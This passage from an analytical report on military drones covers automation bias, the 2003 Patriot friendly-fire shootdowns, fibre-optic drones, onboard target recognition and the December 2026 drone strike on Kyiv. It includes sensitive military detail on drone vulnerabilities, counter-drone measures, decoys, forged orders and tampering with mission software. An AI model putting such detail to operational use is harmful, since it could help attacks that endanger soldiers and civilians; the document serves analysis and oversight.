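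The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but it probably matters a great deal that the cadets could check the answer for themselves, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. An operator with a blurred or late picture is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, so a poor link may increase automation bias as well as hide the target.

Other research also suggests that the setting matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, which is somewhat reassuring about trained operators. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators may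 therefore give the least scrutiny to a weapon with an excellent record, even when it fails.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is not strictly unmanned because it has a crew at its control station, but in 2003 its crews did much the same job as the supervisors of an autonomous weapon. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while its automatic mode puts the human on the loop, meaning the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

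In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any shot. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the radar show a false ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the false target, found an American F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, FlightGlobal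 reports.

The order had arrived intact and the equipment had carried it out, but in automatic mode the order had a different effect from the one the officer intended. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it believed the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

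The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, found that operators had learned to trust the software and that the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had become less aware of aircraft because their training had focused on missiles for 12 years.

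Inattention was only part of the explanation. The task force also found that Patriot batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft, as MIT Technology Review reports. The Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026). The crews had a working link to their own launchers but lacked the information to know that they should use it.

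An Army general later asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but he wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests.

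After the second shootdown, the Air Force reserved the right to approve every Patriot shot. Hawley argues that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. In terms of the always/never dilemma, the new rule made a wrongful shot less likely but also made Patriot much less likely to fire when it should. No more missiles came, so it is unknown how much protection was lost.

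### The case for looser supervision

Hawley does not oppose automation. He argues that when many missiles arrive at once, distrust of the machine becomes as dangerous as too much trust, because operators who insist on checking each shot may be overwhelmed. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

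Firlej and Taeihagh quote the American delegation to the Geneva arms talks, which argued that an operator who approves each recommended strike by reflex exercises little judgement, and that people can exercise judgement through automation. On this view, well-tested software under broad supervision may carry out a controller's intent better than a tired operator who approves every attack. Commanders would exercise their judgement mainly before launch, when they decide where, when and against what to use the weapon.

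An example with invented numbers shows when this might be right. Suppose software picks the wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 attacks. An operator who checks each attack catches half of those errors but also blocks 5 per cent of the correct attacks. The checks prevent 10 wrong attacks and block 49 correct ones, which many controllers would accept if the wrong ones would kill civilians. If better software makes only 2 errors per 1,000, the same operator prevents one wrong attack and blocks about 50 correct ones. The case for individual checks is then weaker, at least if the software performs in war as it did in testing.

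Patriot shows why that last condition matters. Hawley traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else could be mistaken for a missile. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. A supervisor who no longer checks each attack therefore still needs to notice when conditions have changed and be able to stop the whole force.

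### Signs that supervision has become nominal

If operators approve nearly every suggestion, a reviewer can learn little from that, because the software may nearly always be right. A better test is to insert wrong suggestions into exercises, without warning, and count how many the operators reject. The exercises should include correct suggestions that look odd, since an operator who rejects everything unusual isn't exercising judgement either. They should also include cases where the machine raises no alarm, which the West Point experiment did not test.

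A reviewer can also judge oversight by the time spent on each decision. An operator who approves 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each, even without breaks. The reviewer should compare that with the time a trained person needs to check the picture against other information, and should look at the longest waits and busiest minutes as well as the averages.

Other signs are easier to find by talking to operators:

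- They can't say which mode the weapon is in, or what it will do if they stay silent.
- They have no source of information apart from the system that made the suggestion.
- Their training consists of set drills, with few ambiguous or unexpected cases.
- Nobody has aborted an attack, even in an exercise, or those who did got into trouble for it.
- The abort order usually reaches the weapon too late to matter.
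- Standing orders tell them to trust the software more than its test results justify.

The last of these is a decision by commanders, and Kahn and colleagues point out that it could cause wrong attacks even if no operator were biased. Retraining operators would not help until commanders changed the order.

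## Replacing radio with optical fibre

An operator can control a drone through a glass fibre about as thin as a hair instead of by radio. The fibre removes most of the weaknesses of a radio link. Jammers can't reach the signal, outsiders can't easily send false orders, and the operator has a clear picture until impact. However, the drone has a limited range, carries less explosive and costs more, and each one still needs its own pilot.

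### How the cable carries orders

*Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025) explains the mechanism to American soldiers. A factory winds the fibre onto a spool inside a protective shell, and the spool sits under or behind the drone. One end stays with the operator, and the rest unwinds at high speed and with little drag as the drone flies. Because the spool travels with the drone, the fibre that has left it hardly moves. If the spool were on the ground, the drone would have to drag the whole line over every fence and branch on the way.

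Devices at each end turn commands or video into pulses of light and back. The light reflects off the edges of the glass core, so it follows the fibre round bends. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km per second, or 20 km in a ten-thousandth of a second, so almost all the delay comes from the camera, the electronics and the screen.

A fibre has no antenna to pick up a jammer's noise, so the jammer's power and distance no longer matter. Hills and walls don't block the signal either. Braszko adds that fibre-controlled drones can fly into trenches, bunkers and tunnels, and that many can share a small area without interfering with one another's signals.

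The cable also improves oversight. Braszko notes that the sharper picture helps operators tell real vehicles from inflatable decoys. The picture lasts until impact, so the operator can abort later in the flight and report more reliably what the drone hit.

### From Kursk to Lebanon

Anti-tank missiles have trailed guidance wires since the 1950s. CEPA, an American think tank, dates Russia's first use of fibre-optic drones in Ukraine to the spring of 2024. Ukraine saw no need for them at first but changed its mind as jamming improved.

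Russia began to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. According to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026), the Ukrainian force there depended on a single supply route from Sumy to Sudzha, which gave Russian pilots an ideal place to try the new weapon. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, many of them supply trucks and troop carriers, and withdrew in March 2025. The drones clearly contributed, but it is hard to say how much. Russia also used glide bombs and waves of infantry, including North Korean troops, and some of Sutea's evidence comes from strike videos by Russian war bloggers, who have little reason to publish misses.

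Ukraine then caught up quickly. By July 2025, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were making fibre-optic drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?*, and Sutea reports that the authorities approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs within months. In September 2026, Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and the share varies widely by area. In October 2025, a Ukrainian platoon commander near Kharkiv told UNITED24 Media that fibre-optic drones flew 20 to 30 per cent of Russian sorties in his sector but more than half in some others.

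Most of these are small quadcopters, but Russia has also put fibre on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser, said on 19 November 2026 that Russia had stepped up its use of this version in recent days. It flies at a height of about 50 metres, has a range of up to 30 km and can also scout. Russia had tried fibre on the Molniya a year earlier, but it did not become widespread then.

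In late March 2026, the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah released its first video of a fibre-optic drone hitting an Israeli tank (Stracquadanio, 2026, *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*). The group appears to build the drones locally from 3D-printed parts and civilian electronics. Rebels in Mali and Myanmar have reportedly used fibre-optic drones too (Euromaidan Press, *Russia found Ukraine’s drone weakness*). An armed group without an advanced electronics industry can therefore keep control of its drones even against an army with very good jammers.

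### Range, weight and price

During the Kursk fighting, CEPA described cables of up to 10 km, with newer models going further. A Ukrainian pilot later told Euromaidan Press that 10 to 20 km was typical and that some units had reached 32 km. By April 2026 the longest recorded cables were about 50 km, according to an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026). *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese company now sells reels of 70, 80 and 100 km in Russia, but a sales offer isn't evidence that anyone has flown a drone that far.

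Each extra kilometre of fibre adds weight and cost. Standard fibre with its plastic coating weighs roughly 70 grams per km, not counting the spool. ИноСМИ's *Россия мастерски переиграла Киев* (2026), a Russian translation of a Financial Times report, says that the price of high-quality fibre rose from about $4 per km to almost $30 in the spring of 2026. The table shows the weights and costs these figures imply.

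| Length of cable | Weight of fibre | Cost at $4 per km | Cost at $30 per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 0.4 kg | $24 | $180 |
| 15 km | 1.1 kg | $60 | $450 |
| 30 km | 2.1 kg | $120 | $900 |
| 50 km | 3.5 kg | $200 | $1,500 |
| 100 km | 7 kg | $400 | $3,000 |

The 100 km reels cost even more than the table suggests, at about $4,515 each.

The weight of the fibre matters because these drones are small. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*, describes a model that carries 1 kg and flies 6 km on fibre. On such a drone, 15 km of fibre would weigh as much as the payload. A designer who wants more range has to accept a smaller warhead or build a bigger drone. 24 Канал's *Нові FPV-дрони "Української бронетехніки" дістають ворона на відстані до 25 кілометрів* (2026) reports on two Ukrainian models that carry heavy warheads and have a stated range of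 25 km, but they are 15-inch drones, while Mukhina's example is a five-inch one. Bigger drones are slower and louder, which makes them easier to shoot down.

The head of the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries told the Financial Times that the fibre alone for a drone with a 30 km range can now cost nearly $1,000. A Starlink terminal costs $300, and many manufacturers prefer Starlink or ordinary radio to fibre. Terminal guidance is another way to get through jamming near the target and is often cheaper. These prices cast some doubt on a widely repeated estimate, from an expert close to Hezbollah, that the group's drones cost $300 to $400 each. At $30 per km, 10 km of fibre would cost $300, which is most of that sum, so the estimate probably assumes short cables or fibre bought before the price rise.

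Demand from AI data centres and the two armies pushed up the price of fibre. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* reports that one Ukrainian firm saw a tenfold rise, and that Russia secured 37 million miles (about 60 million km) of cable. The Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities estimated that sales of fibre for drones could reach 146 million km in 2026, up 155 per cent on 2025. That looks high, because Ukraine planned to build at least 3 million FPV drones in the year and observers expected Russia to build 3.5 million. The estimate would allow more than 22 km of fibre for each of these drones, including those controlled by radio. Stockpiles, wasted fibre and ground robots may account for some of the difference.

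China makes more than half of the world's optical fibre, and only a few Chinese companies can produce it on an industrial scale. Russia's only fibre factory shut down after Ukrainian drones hit it in 2025. According to a Ukrainian trader, Russia buys centrally and in bulk from Chinese suppliers, while Ukraine's orders are spread over hundreds of companies and middlemen. Both armies have therefore replaced some of their dependence on network owners with dependence on fibre suppliers. A supplier's power takes effect more slowly. By withholding fibre, it could deprive a force of new drones over several months, but it can't stop a drone in flight or disable a spool already in a depot.

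### Broken cables and exposed crews

Braszko reports that the cables rarely snag, even in forests, because a fast drone lays its fibre behind it without pulling on it. But one pilot told Euromaidan Press that long flights have to be low and straight, or the cable may sag and catch on something. A drone can also cut its own fibre with a propeller or break it by circling an object, and another drone can sever it by flying across it. Extreme weather makes these problems worse. A long cable also catches the air, which makes the drone harder to steer. Reliable figures on how often cables break are hard to find.

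Most systems now carry a backup radio in case the cable breaks, according to Euromaidan Press. This brings back some of radio's weaknesses. An enemy can jam the backup, and if the drone accepts radio orders while the cable is intact, an outsider could try to forge them. Reviewers should therefore check when the drone's radio receiver is active and whether it authenticates orders.

The length of the cable also limits how far the crew can stay from the target. With 15 km of fibre and a target 10 km behind the enemy's front line, the ground end of the cable can be at most 5 km behind the crew's own front line. A fibre pilot could work from another city, as pilots who use satellite links can, only if a second link connected the ground end of the cable to the control room, and an enemy could attack that link.

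After a flight, the cable stays on the ground and leads back to the launch site. CEPA describes a Ukrainian unit that followed cables to a Russian drone base and hit it. Several cables from one spot are especially revealing, and frost or sunlight can make them glint. But the pilot who spoke to Euromaidan Press said that tracing cables becomes nearly impossible once enough of them cover the ground. A fibre crew also sends out almost no radio signal for the enemy to locate. Stracquadanio reports that launch sites for these drones are much harder to find than those of other drones. The cable probably makes crews harder to find overall, but it forces them to work closer to the enemy.

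### What defenders can do

Defenders have no radio signal to detect or jam, so they have to find the drone itself, block its path, break its cable or attack its crew. Soldiers of Ukraine's 93rd Brigade often find reels of fibre beside damaged vehicles, including some that had carried jammers.

- **Radar and interceptors.** The Ukrainian drone unit known as Magyar's Birds says that its mobile radars detect fibre-optic drones several kilometres away, in time to send interceptor drones against them. CEPA calls the method effective but notes that the radars have a short range and that the enemy can detect them. It gives no success rate.
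- **Nets.** Ukrainian units hang nets over roads, positions and vehicles. A net can make a drone explode early and at a distance, which gives people inside a vehicle a chance to survive. But nets burn and melt, and a drone can land underneath one and wait for a target.
- **Guns.** An engineer who helps Ukraine described shotguns to Euromaidan Press as "fairly effective". The 93rd Brigade's spokeswoman said that when Russian pilots spot her unit's mobile teams of shooters, they tend to fly elsewhere. That protects the road the teams are watching but may only move the danger to another one.
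- **Cutting the cable.** A soldier who sees the fibre can cut it with scissors. Some Ukrainian teams reportedly set up tungsten wires that heat up and break any fibre that touches them, after which the drone falls and sometimes explodes. The platoon commander who described this to UNITED24 Media had heard of it from others and had not seen it work. Other defenders use spinning cables.
- **Attacking the launch site.** This removes the pilot as well as the drone, but it depends on tracing cables or on predicting where crews will set up.

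Sutea concluded in February 2026 that no single measure solves the problem of fibre-optic drones. A few months later, Israel had to look for solutions quickly. *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat* (Diamond, 2026) describes drones that flew undetected over southern Lebanon and northern Israel and struck Merkava tanks. By June some new defences were in use, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reports progress against Hezbollah drones*. Most of the evidence is soldiers' impressions and claims by the units and ministries involved. It supports the view that layers of defence stop some of these drones, but it is not enough to estimate how many.

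All of these measures aim to destroy the drone, stop it or cut it off. None of them makes it obey somebody else.

### Secure control that still needs a pilot

A cable protects against false orders better than against the other two failures of obedience. To take over a drone controlled only by fibre, an outsider would have to capture the ground station, tamper with the equipment beforehand, or reach the cable and insert a signal during the flight. Braszko writes that current methods of interfering with these drones require physical access to the cable and have not been very successful. Genuine orders are also much more likely to arrive by cable, though a break can still stop them. Because a person steers the drone for the whole flight, it makes few choices of its own that could go against its orders.

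Steering a fibre-optic drone takes the pilot's full attention. In the fan-out formula, the time the drone can be left alone is close to zero, so one operator can handle only one drone. Some fibre-optic drones are a partial exception because they land beside a road and wait for a vehicle. One person could perhaps watch the pictures from several of these, but could fly only one at a time in an attack.

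A pilot can fly many drones one after another, so a force needs far fewer pilots than drones. Suppose it launches 9,000 drones a day, roughly what either side's planned output for 2026 would allow, and each takes a pilot half an hour to prepare and half an hour to fly. If the launches are spread evenly over the day, about 375 pilots are busy at any moment, and three shifts require about 1,100. The real number would be higher, because attacks come in bursts and crews are scattered along a long front. Pilots also need special training to handle the cable, although simulators shorten it.

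Dependence on pilots constrains the controller, which has to recruit them, protect them within range of the enemy and keep them loyal. For a legislator who worries about misuse, this dependence is a safeguard, because every attack requires a pilot who can see the target and refuse. Automation bias also has less influence, because the pilot does more than approve a machine's suggestion. But the pilot may not refuse, and the cable works just as reliably for one who is willing to commit an atrocity.

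The safeguard also depends on armies' current practice of having people steer these drones. The fibre itself doesn't require a person at the other end. A computer on the ground could send the steering commands instead, and the link would be just as hard to jam. A cable alone therefore doesn't show that a person is in control, so a reviewer should compare the number of pilots on duty with the number of drones in the air.

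Fibre is also unsuitable for long patrols or for strikes hundreds of kilometres away. Crews can't reel the cable back in, and a drone that circles or doubles back risks breaking it, so the method works best for a single flight to a target within a few dozen kilometres. Even within that range, a commander who wants 1,000 drones to attack at the same time needs 1,000 pilots close enough to fly them, or drones that can do some of the piloting themselves.

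## Moving decisions on board

Drones that do some of their own piloting depend less on their links, and one person can launch more of them. How much influence the controller loses depends on which decisions move on board.

### Five steps of delegation

| Step | What the onboard computer works out | What the controller gives up | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding course | Small corrections for wind and height | Almost nothing | Route, target and attack |
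| Navigating by images of the ground | Where the drone is and how to reach its destination | The chance to correct the route, if there is no link | Destination |
| Keeping a lock on a marked target | How to steer into the target | The last seconds in which someone could abort, if the link fails | Target |
| Recognising a class of target | Whether an object is, say, a tank | A human look at the object, unless someone has to confirm it | The class, and perhaps each attack |
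| Choosing among targets | Which object to attack, and when | The choice of target and the chance to refuse it | Area, class and time of launch |

Each step costs the controller much more when the link fails, because nobody can then overrule the computer.

A drone that can recognize targets may need no new equipment to choose which ones to attack. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that some systems can already find and classify targets, leaving the operator only to confirm the attack. The same hardware and software could attack without that confirmation. As with the Altius, the only difference may then be in the operating procedure, which an inspector can't see by taking the drone apart.

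### Navigating by images of the ground

A drone can find its position by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain whose coordinates are known. The drone is probably where the two match best. Between matches it relies on motion sensors, whose errors grow with time.

American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this method in the 1980s, and Russia's Kh-101 missile does it with a 25 MHz processor in a unit that weighs about 20 kg, according to the Molfar study. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts the price of one at about $100. Russia has built such a computer into a module called Susanin. According to the Molfar study, Russia uses the module on the Molniya and on two models of the Geran, its family of long-range attack drones. The Geran began as a copy of the Iranian Shahed, and Ukrainians still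 often call it the Shahed.

In late September, Zoria (2026) reported in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine* a monitoring channel's claim that the jet-powered Geran-5 could steer by the terrain below. Ukrainian officials had not confirmed the claim. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that two weeks later Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, said Geran drones were navigating with stored Google map imagery.

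Navigating by matching camera images to stored pictures arguably makes a drone more obedient. Jamming satellite signals no longer stops it from reaching the place its controller chose, and a false satellite position no longer sends it off course if the software relies on the camera instead. But fog, darkness, fresh snow or out-of-date pictures can spoil the match, and fields and forests have few landmarks. The drone will also still fly to the wrong place if a planner enters the wrong coordinates.

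Meanwhile, Russia kept using live control. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range Russian drones that carry cameras and use mesh networks, in which each drone passes on signals for the others. Orders can then reach a drone far beyond the range of the operator's transmitter.

### Finishing an attack on a marked target

In terminal guidance, the operator flies the drone until the target appears on the screen and then marks it. The software stores that patch of the picture, looks for the most similar patch in each new picture and steers towards it. At 30 pictures a second, a truck at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between pictures, so the software has to search only a small area. If the signal fails, the tracking continues, because the camera and the computer are both on the drone.

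Simple tracking software can follow a target without identifying it. It will track a grain truck as reliably as a missile launcher, and it may switch to another vehicle if smoke briefly hides the target.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video from a Ukrainian drone that Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The drone loses its signal several times early on. At 56 seconds, the screen shows the drone waiting for someone to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the on-screen label changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies to the marked point without further input.

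Suppose a jammer breaks the link to a drone 500 metres from the truck it is attacking. At 100 km/h, the drone needs 18 seconds to cover that distance, and without terminal guidance it will probably miss. Terminal guidance lets the attack go ahead, but nobody can abort it if civilians walk up to the truck in that time. If the link breaks 3 km out, before the pilot has seen the target, terminal guidance doesn't help because there is nothing to lock on to. Euromaidan Press lists this as a limitation, along with the system's inability to aim at the weak points of an armoured vehicle.

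Drones can also lose their signal without enemy interference. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, on the Hornet, an attack drone that operators control through Starlink. The Hornet can lose its connection in a sharp turn or a steep dive, but target lock lets it finish the attack. Zhluktenko stressed that a person still makes the final choice of target and that Ukraine's drones are not yet fully autonomous.

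The evidence on how much terminal guidance improves the hit rate is poor. The Royal United Services Institute estimated in February 2025 that 20 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones reached their targets without it. The figure in circulation for drones with terminal guidance is 80 per cent, which comes from a Forbes headline that Euromaidan Press reproduces. The headline presents the figure as a claim for Ukrainian AI drones and adds that human pilots remain superior. It doesn't give the type of target, the amount of jamming or who counted the hits.

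The two figures may measure different things. If half of all drones launched get close enough to lock on, and 80 per cent of those hit, then 40 per cent of the drones launched hit their targets. An advertiser quoting 80 per cent and a commander complaining about 40 could both be telling the truth. A fair trial would use the same pilots, targets and jamming, with the software on for half the flights, and would count every drone launched. A reviewer whose own armed forces are buying such a system should ask for one.

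### Recognising and choosing targets

The most discussed case of 2026 is the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia also flies on fibre. On 1 July Beskrestnov said that one had attacked a Ukrainian target without a pilot (Lenta.ru, *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота*, 2026). On 6 July a Molniya hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its own target, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes what appears to be the same wreck, in which Ukrainian investigators found a small commercial Nvidia computer and object-recognition software that was still readable because its makers had not encrypted it. By September, Lenta.ru reported, Beskrestnov was describing autonomous search and attack as a feature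 of the whole Molniya family.

The wreckage is good evidence of what the drone could do but weaker evidence of what happened on 6 July, because a person could have set the petrol station's coordinates before launch or picked the station as a target over a link. Nobody can call the strike a mistake without also knowing what the Russians had set the drone to look for. The drone's software is readable and may show this, which makes the wreck unusually valuable to outsiders. Almost all the public information comes from the Ukrainian side, since the Russian reports repeat Beskrestnov.

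Ukraine is also moving decisions on board. LB.ua reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade have described using the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Its software picks out a target from a database, locks on and follows it until impact, with or without a pilot.

How often such software attacks the wrong thing depends on where it is used as well as on its quality. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of missile launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of trucks for launchers. In an area with 5 launchers and 1,000 trucks, it will on average pick out 4.5 launchers and 10 trucks, so more than two thirds of its targets will be trucks. On a military base with 5 launchers and 50 trucks, it would still pick out 4.5 launchers on average, but only 0.5 trucks. Results from a test range are therefore a poor guide to how often the software would pick the wrong targets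 in a city.

### Kyiv, 2 December 2026

Russia launched 77 drones at Ukraine the night before the attack, 52 of them jet-powered, according to Ukrainian air force figures in *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day* (Rannou, 2026). The attacks on Kyiv continued in daylight. In Focus' *Куда попало* (2026), air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat counted about 36 drones resembling the Geran-5 during the day, most of them bound for Kyiv, and said the attack was heaviest between 13:00 and 18:00. He said the defenders had stopped a large share, but that there had been direct hits and falling debris.

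A drone struck near the entrance of the German embassy at around 4 pm, and debris set cars on fire, according to Meduza's *Russian drones hit central Kyiv, killing at least 6* (2026). Harvey and Gak (2026) report in *German embassy and Ukrainian opera center damaged in Russian attacks on Kyiv* that the attack also damaged the National Opera opposite and killed a member of its orchestra. According to the authorities' figures in NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people, injuring 47, and damaging four apartment buildings, an educational institution and 37 vehicles. Early reports gave lower counts.

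Beskrestnov's explanation that evening was that two "domes" of jamming protected the capital. One kept Shaheds from using GPS to reach their targets, and the other blocked those that operators steered by radio. As a result, he said, Kyiv was "being shelled practically 'at random' based on the autonomous guidance system", as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* (2026). He added that jamming can neither bring down a Shahed nor send it to a particular area. According to NV, he said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but that Russia had used a different routine that day. Under that routine, the drones strike wherever they happen to be, according to the headline of Stanovych (2026), *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*.

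Journalists photographed the damage, and Germany summoned the Russian ambassador. But nobody outside the Ukrainian government has publicly confirmed that jamming had cut off the drones that hit the city, or shown what their software did next. Beskrestnov knows these systems well, but he was also defending them. In his post he was explaining why the capital had suffered so badly, and he blamed a shortage of imported missiles. It is also unclear what he meant by "autonomous guidance". A drone that navigates well by pictures of the ground should hit the address it was given, so random hits suggest that the navigation failed, that the drones picked buildings themselves, or that they just dived.

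The pattern of damage doesn't settle the matter either, because drones that air defences shoot down also fall in arbitrary places. If ten drones had hit random points in Kyiv's roughly 840 square kilometres, the chance that one would land within 300 metres of the opera house would be about 1 in 300. A hit there is weaker evidence of deliberate targeting than that figure suggests, because people would have found a hit near any of the city's dozens of embassies just as remarkable, and many of the drones were probably heading for the centre anyway.

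There are two main rival explanations:

- **Russia meant to hit the district.** Hours before the strike, Moscow had again told Western diplomats to leave, according to The Irish Times' *Moscow calls on western diplomats to leave as it steps up attacks* (2026). Vlasti.net's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, lists damage in recent weeks to the Dutch, Brazilian and Austrian embassies and the British ambassador's residence. The head of Ukraine's presidential office, Kyrylo Budanov, accused Russia of openly targeting diplomatic missions. The military analyst Rob Lee sees a greater Russian willingness to take risks, since Russia rarely attacked the government quarter by day before September.
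- **Russia was testing its software.** The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin argues that Russia is using the city to calibrate optical guidance, and collects the results from videos that residents post online. Luzghin counts 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, according to Kryzhanivska. Daylight does suit cameras, but it also frightens more people.

These explanations can all be partly true. Planners who wanted to hit the centre could have sent the drones there, accepted that jamming would stop many from finding their exact targets, and studied the results. But Budanov's accusation is hard to reconcile with Beskrestnov's account, because a drone that strikes at random hasn't targeted an embassy.

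If Beskrestnov is right, jamming protected particular targets, such as a headquarters or a power station, but the warheads still came down somewhere in a city of about three million people. The drones probably didn't disobey anyone, because someone in Russia had set them in advance to strike even if they were jammed. Any controller has to choose what a drone does when the link and the satellite signal fail. A controller who only wants explosions in the enemy's capital loses much less from that failure than one who cares which building is hit. A government that is indifferent to civilian deaths therefore gives up less by delegating decisions to its drones.

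### Attacking a drone that has no link

The enemy can still interfere with a drone that takes no live orders, though by other means. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), an officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit helps to defend Kyiv, describes his methods. For a time, his soldiers could pose as a Russian drone's operator and send a command that made it disconnect and fall to the ground. This is a rare public claim that false orders have worked against military drones, and a drone without a receiver would be immune to such orders. His unit has also exploited drones that turn back when they lose their signal. By switching the jammer on and off, it keeps them going back and forth until they run out of fuel. The enemy can exploit any fixed onboard rule in a similar way once it has worked out what the rule is.

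Decoys exploit the rules software uses to recognise targets. A human pilot may notice that a tank has left no tracks or that its barrel sags, but software detects such signs only if it was trained to. If an army puts 20 convincing dummies beside 5 real launchers, four fifths of the attacks will go to the dummies. Decoys also give the enemy some influence over where the drones strike. A dummy beside a clinic could draw an attack that no operator would have approved. Smoke, glare and camouflage are simpler ways to blind or mislead the camera. All these methods change what the drone perceives but do not let the enemy command it.

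The most serious attacks on autonomous drones take place before launch, because each drone carries its own orders: the mission, the stored maps, the list of target types and the software that interprets them. A corrupted update reaches every drone that installs it, whereas a jammer affects only the drones within its range. Operators may not discover the corruption until the drones begin an attack that nobody can call off.

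As on the radio link, encryption keeps information secret, while authentication guards against tampering. The Molniya's makers left its software readable, so the Ukrainians could learn what it looks for and design decoys to match. Encryption would have made that harder. To stop tampering, the makers would need to digitally sign the software and the mission, so that the drone rejects anything altered.

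A signature does not protect against misuse by the people who hold the signing key. Onboard autonomy also removes the safeguard that many pilots provide, because a handful of people can write one mission file for a thousand drones. Reviewers should therefore ask who can change the list of target types, whether a second person must approve the change, and whether the force records which version each drone flew with. They should also check that a few randomly chosen drones from a depot run the software version that passed the tests.

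### Whether full autonomy is where armies are heading

The Molfar study argues that Russia is deliberately working towards drones that find, classify and attack targets with no human involvement. Its military argument is that this autonomy would help drones attack moving targets far behind the front. A drone without a link can attack a bridge because the bridge's coordinates are known in advance, but to attack a train or a convoy it needs either a network such as Starlink or software that can find the target itself. The study adds that even if the software is wrong a quarter of the time, using large numbers of drones makes up for the errors.

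That last argument holds when drones miss their targets, but not when they attack the wrong ones. A commander who sends 1,000 drones with a 25 per cent error rate may still destroy enough convoys, but up to 250 drones will have attacked something else. Sending more drones increases the number of wrong attacks, and whether that matters depends, again, on the controller.

The title of LB.ua's interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо*, means "it is no longer possible to stop the development". Savanevskyi has a commercial interest in that view because he is communications director of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells modules for terminal guidance. Jamming is only one of the pressures behind the development. 24 Канал reports that Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, another Ukrainian manufacturer, told reporters that autonomous functions also let one operator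 control more drones. An army short of soldiers would want that even without jamming.

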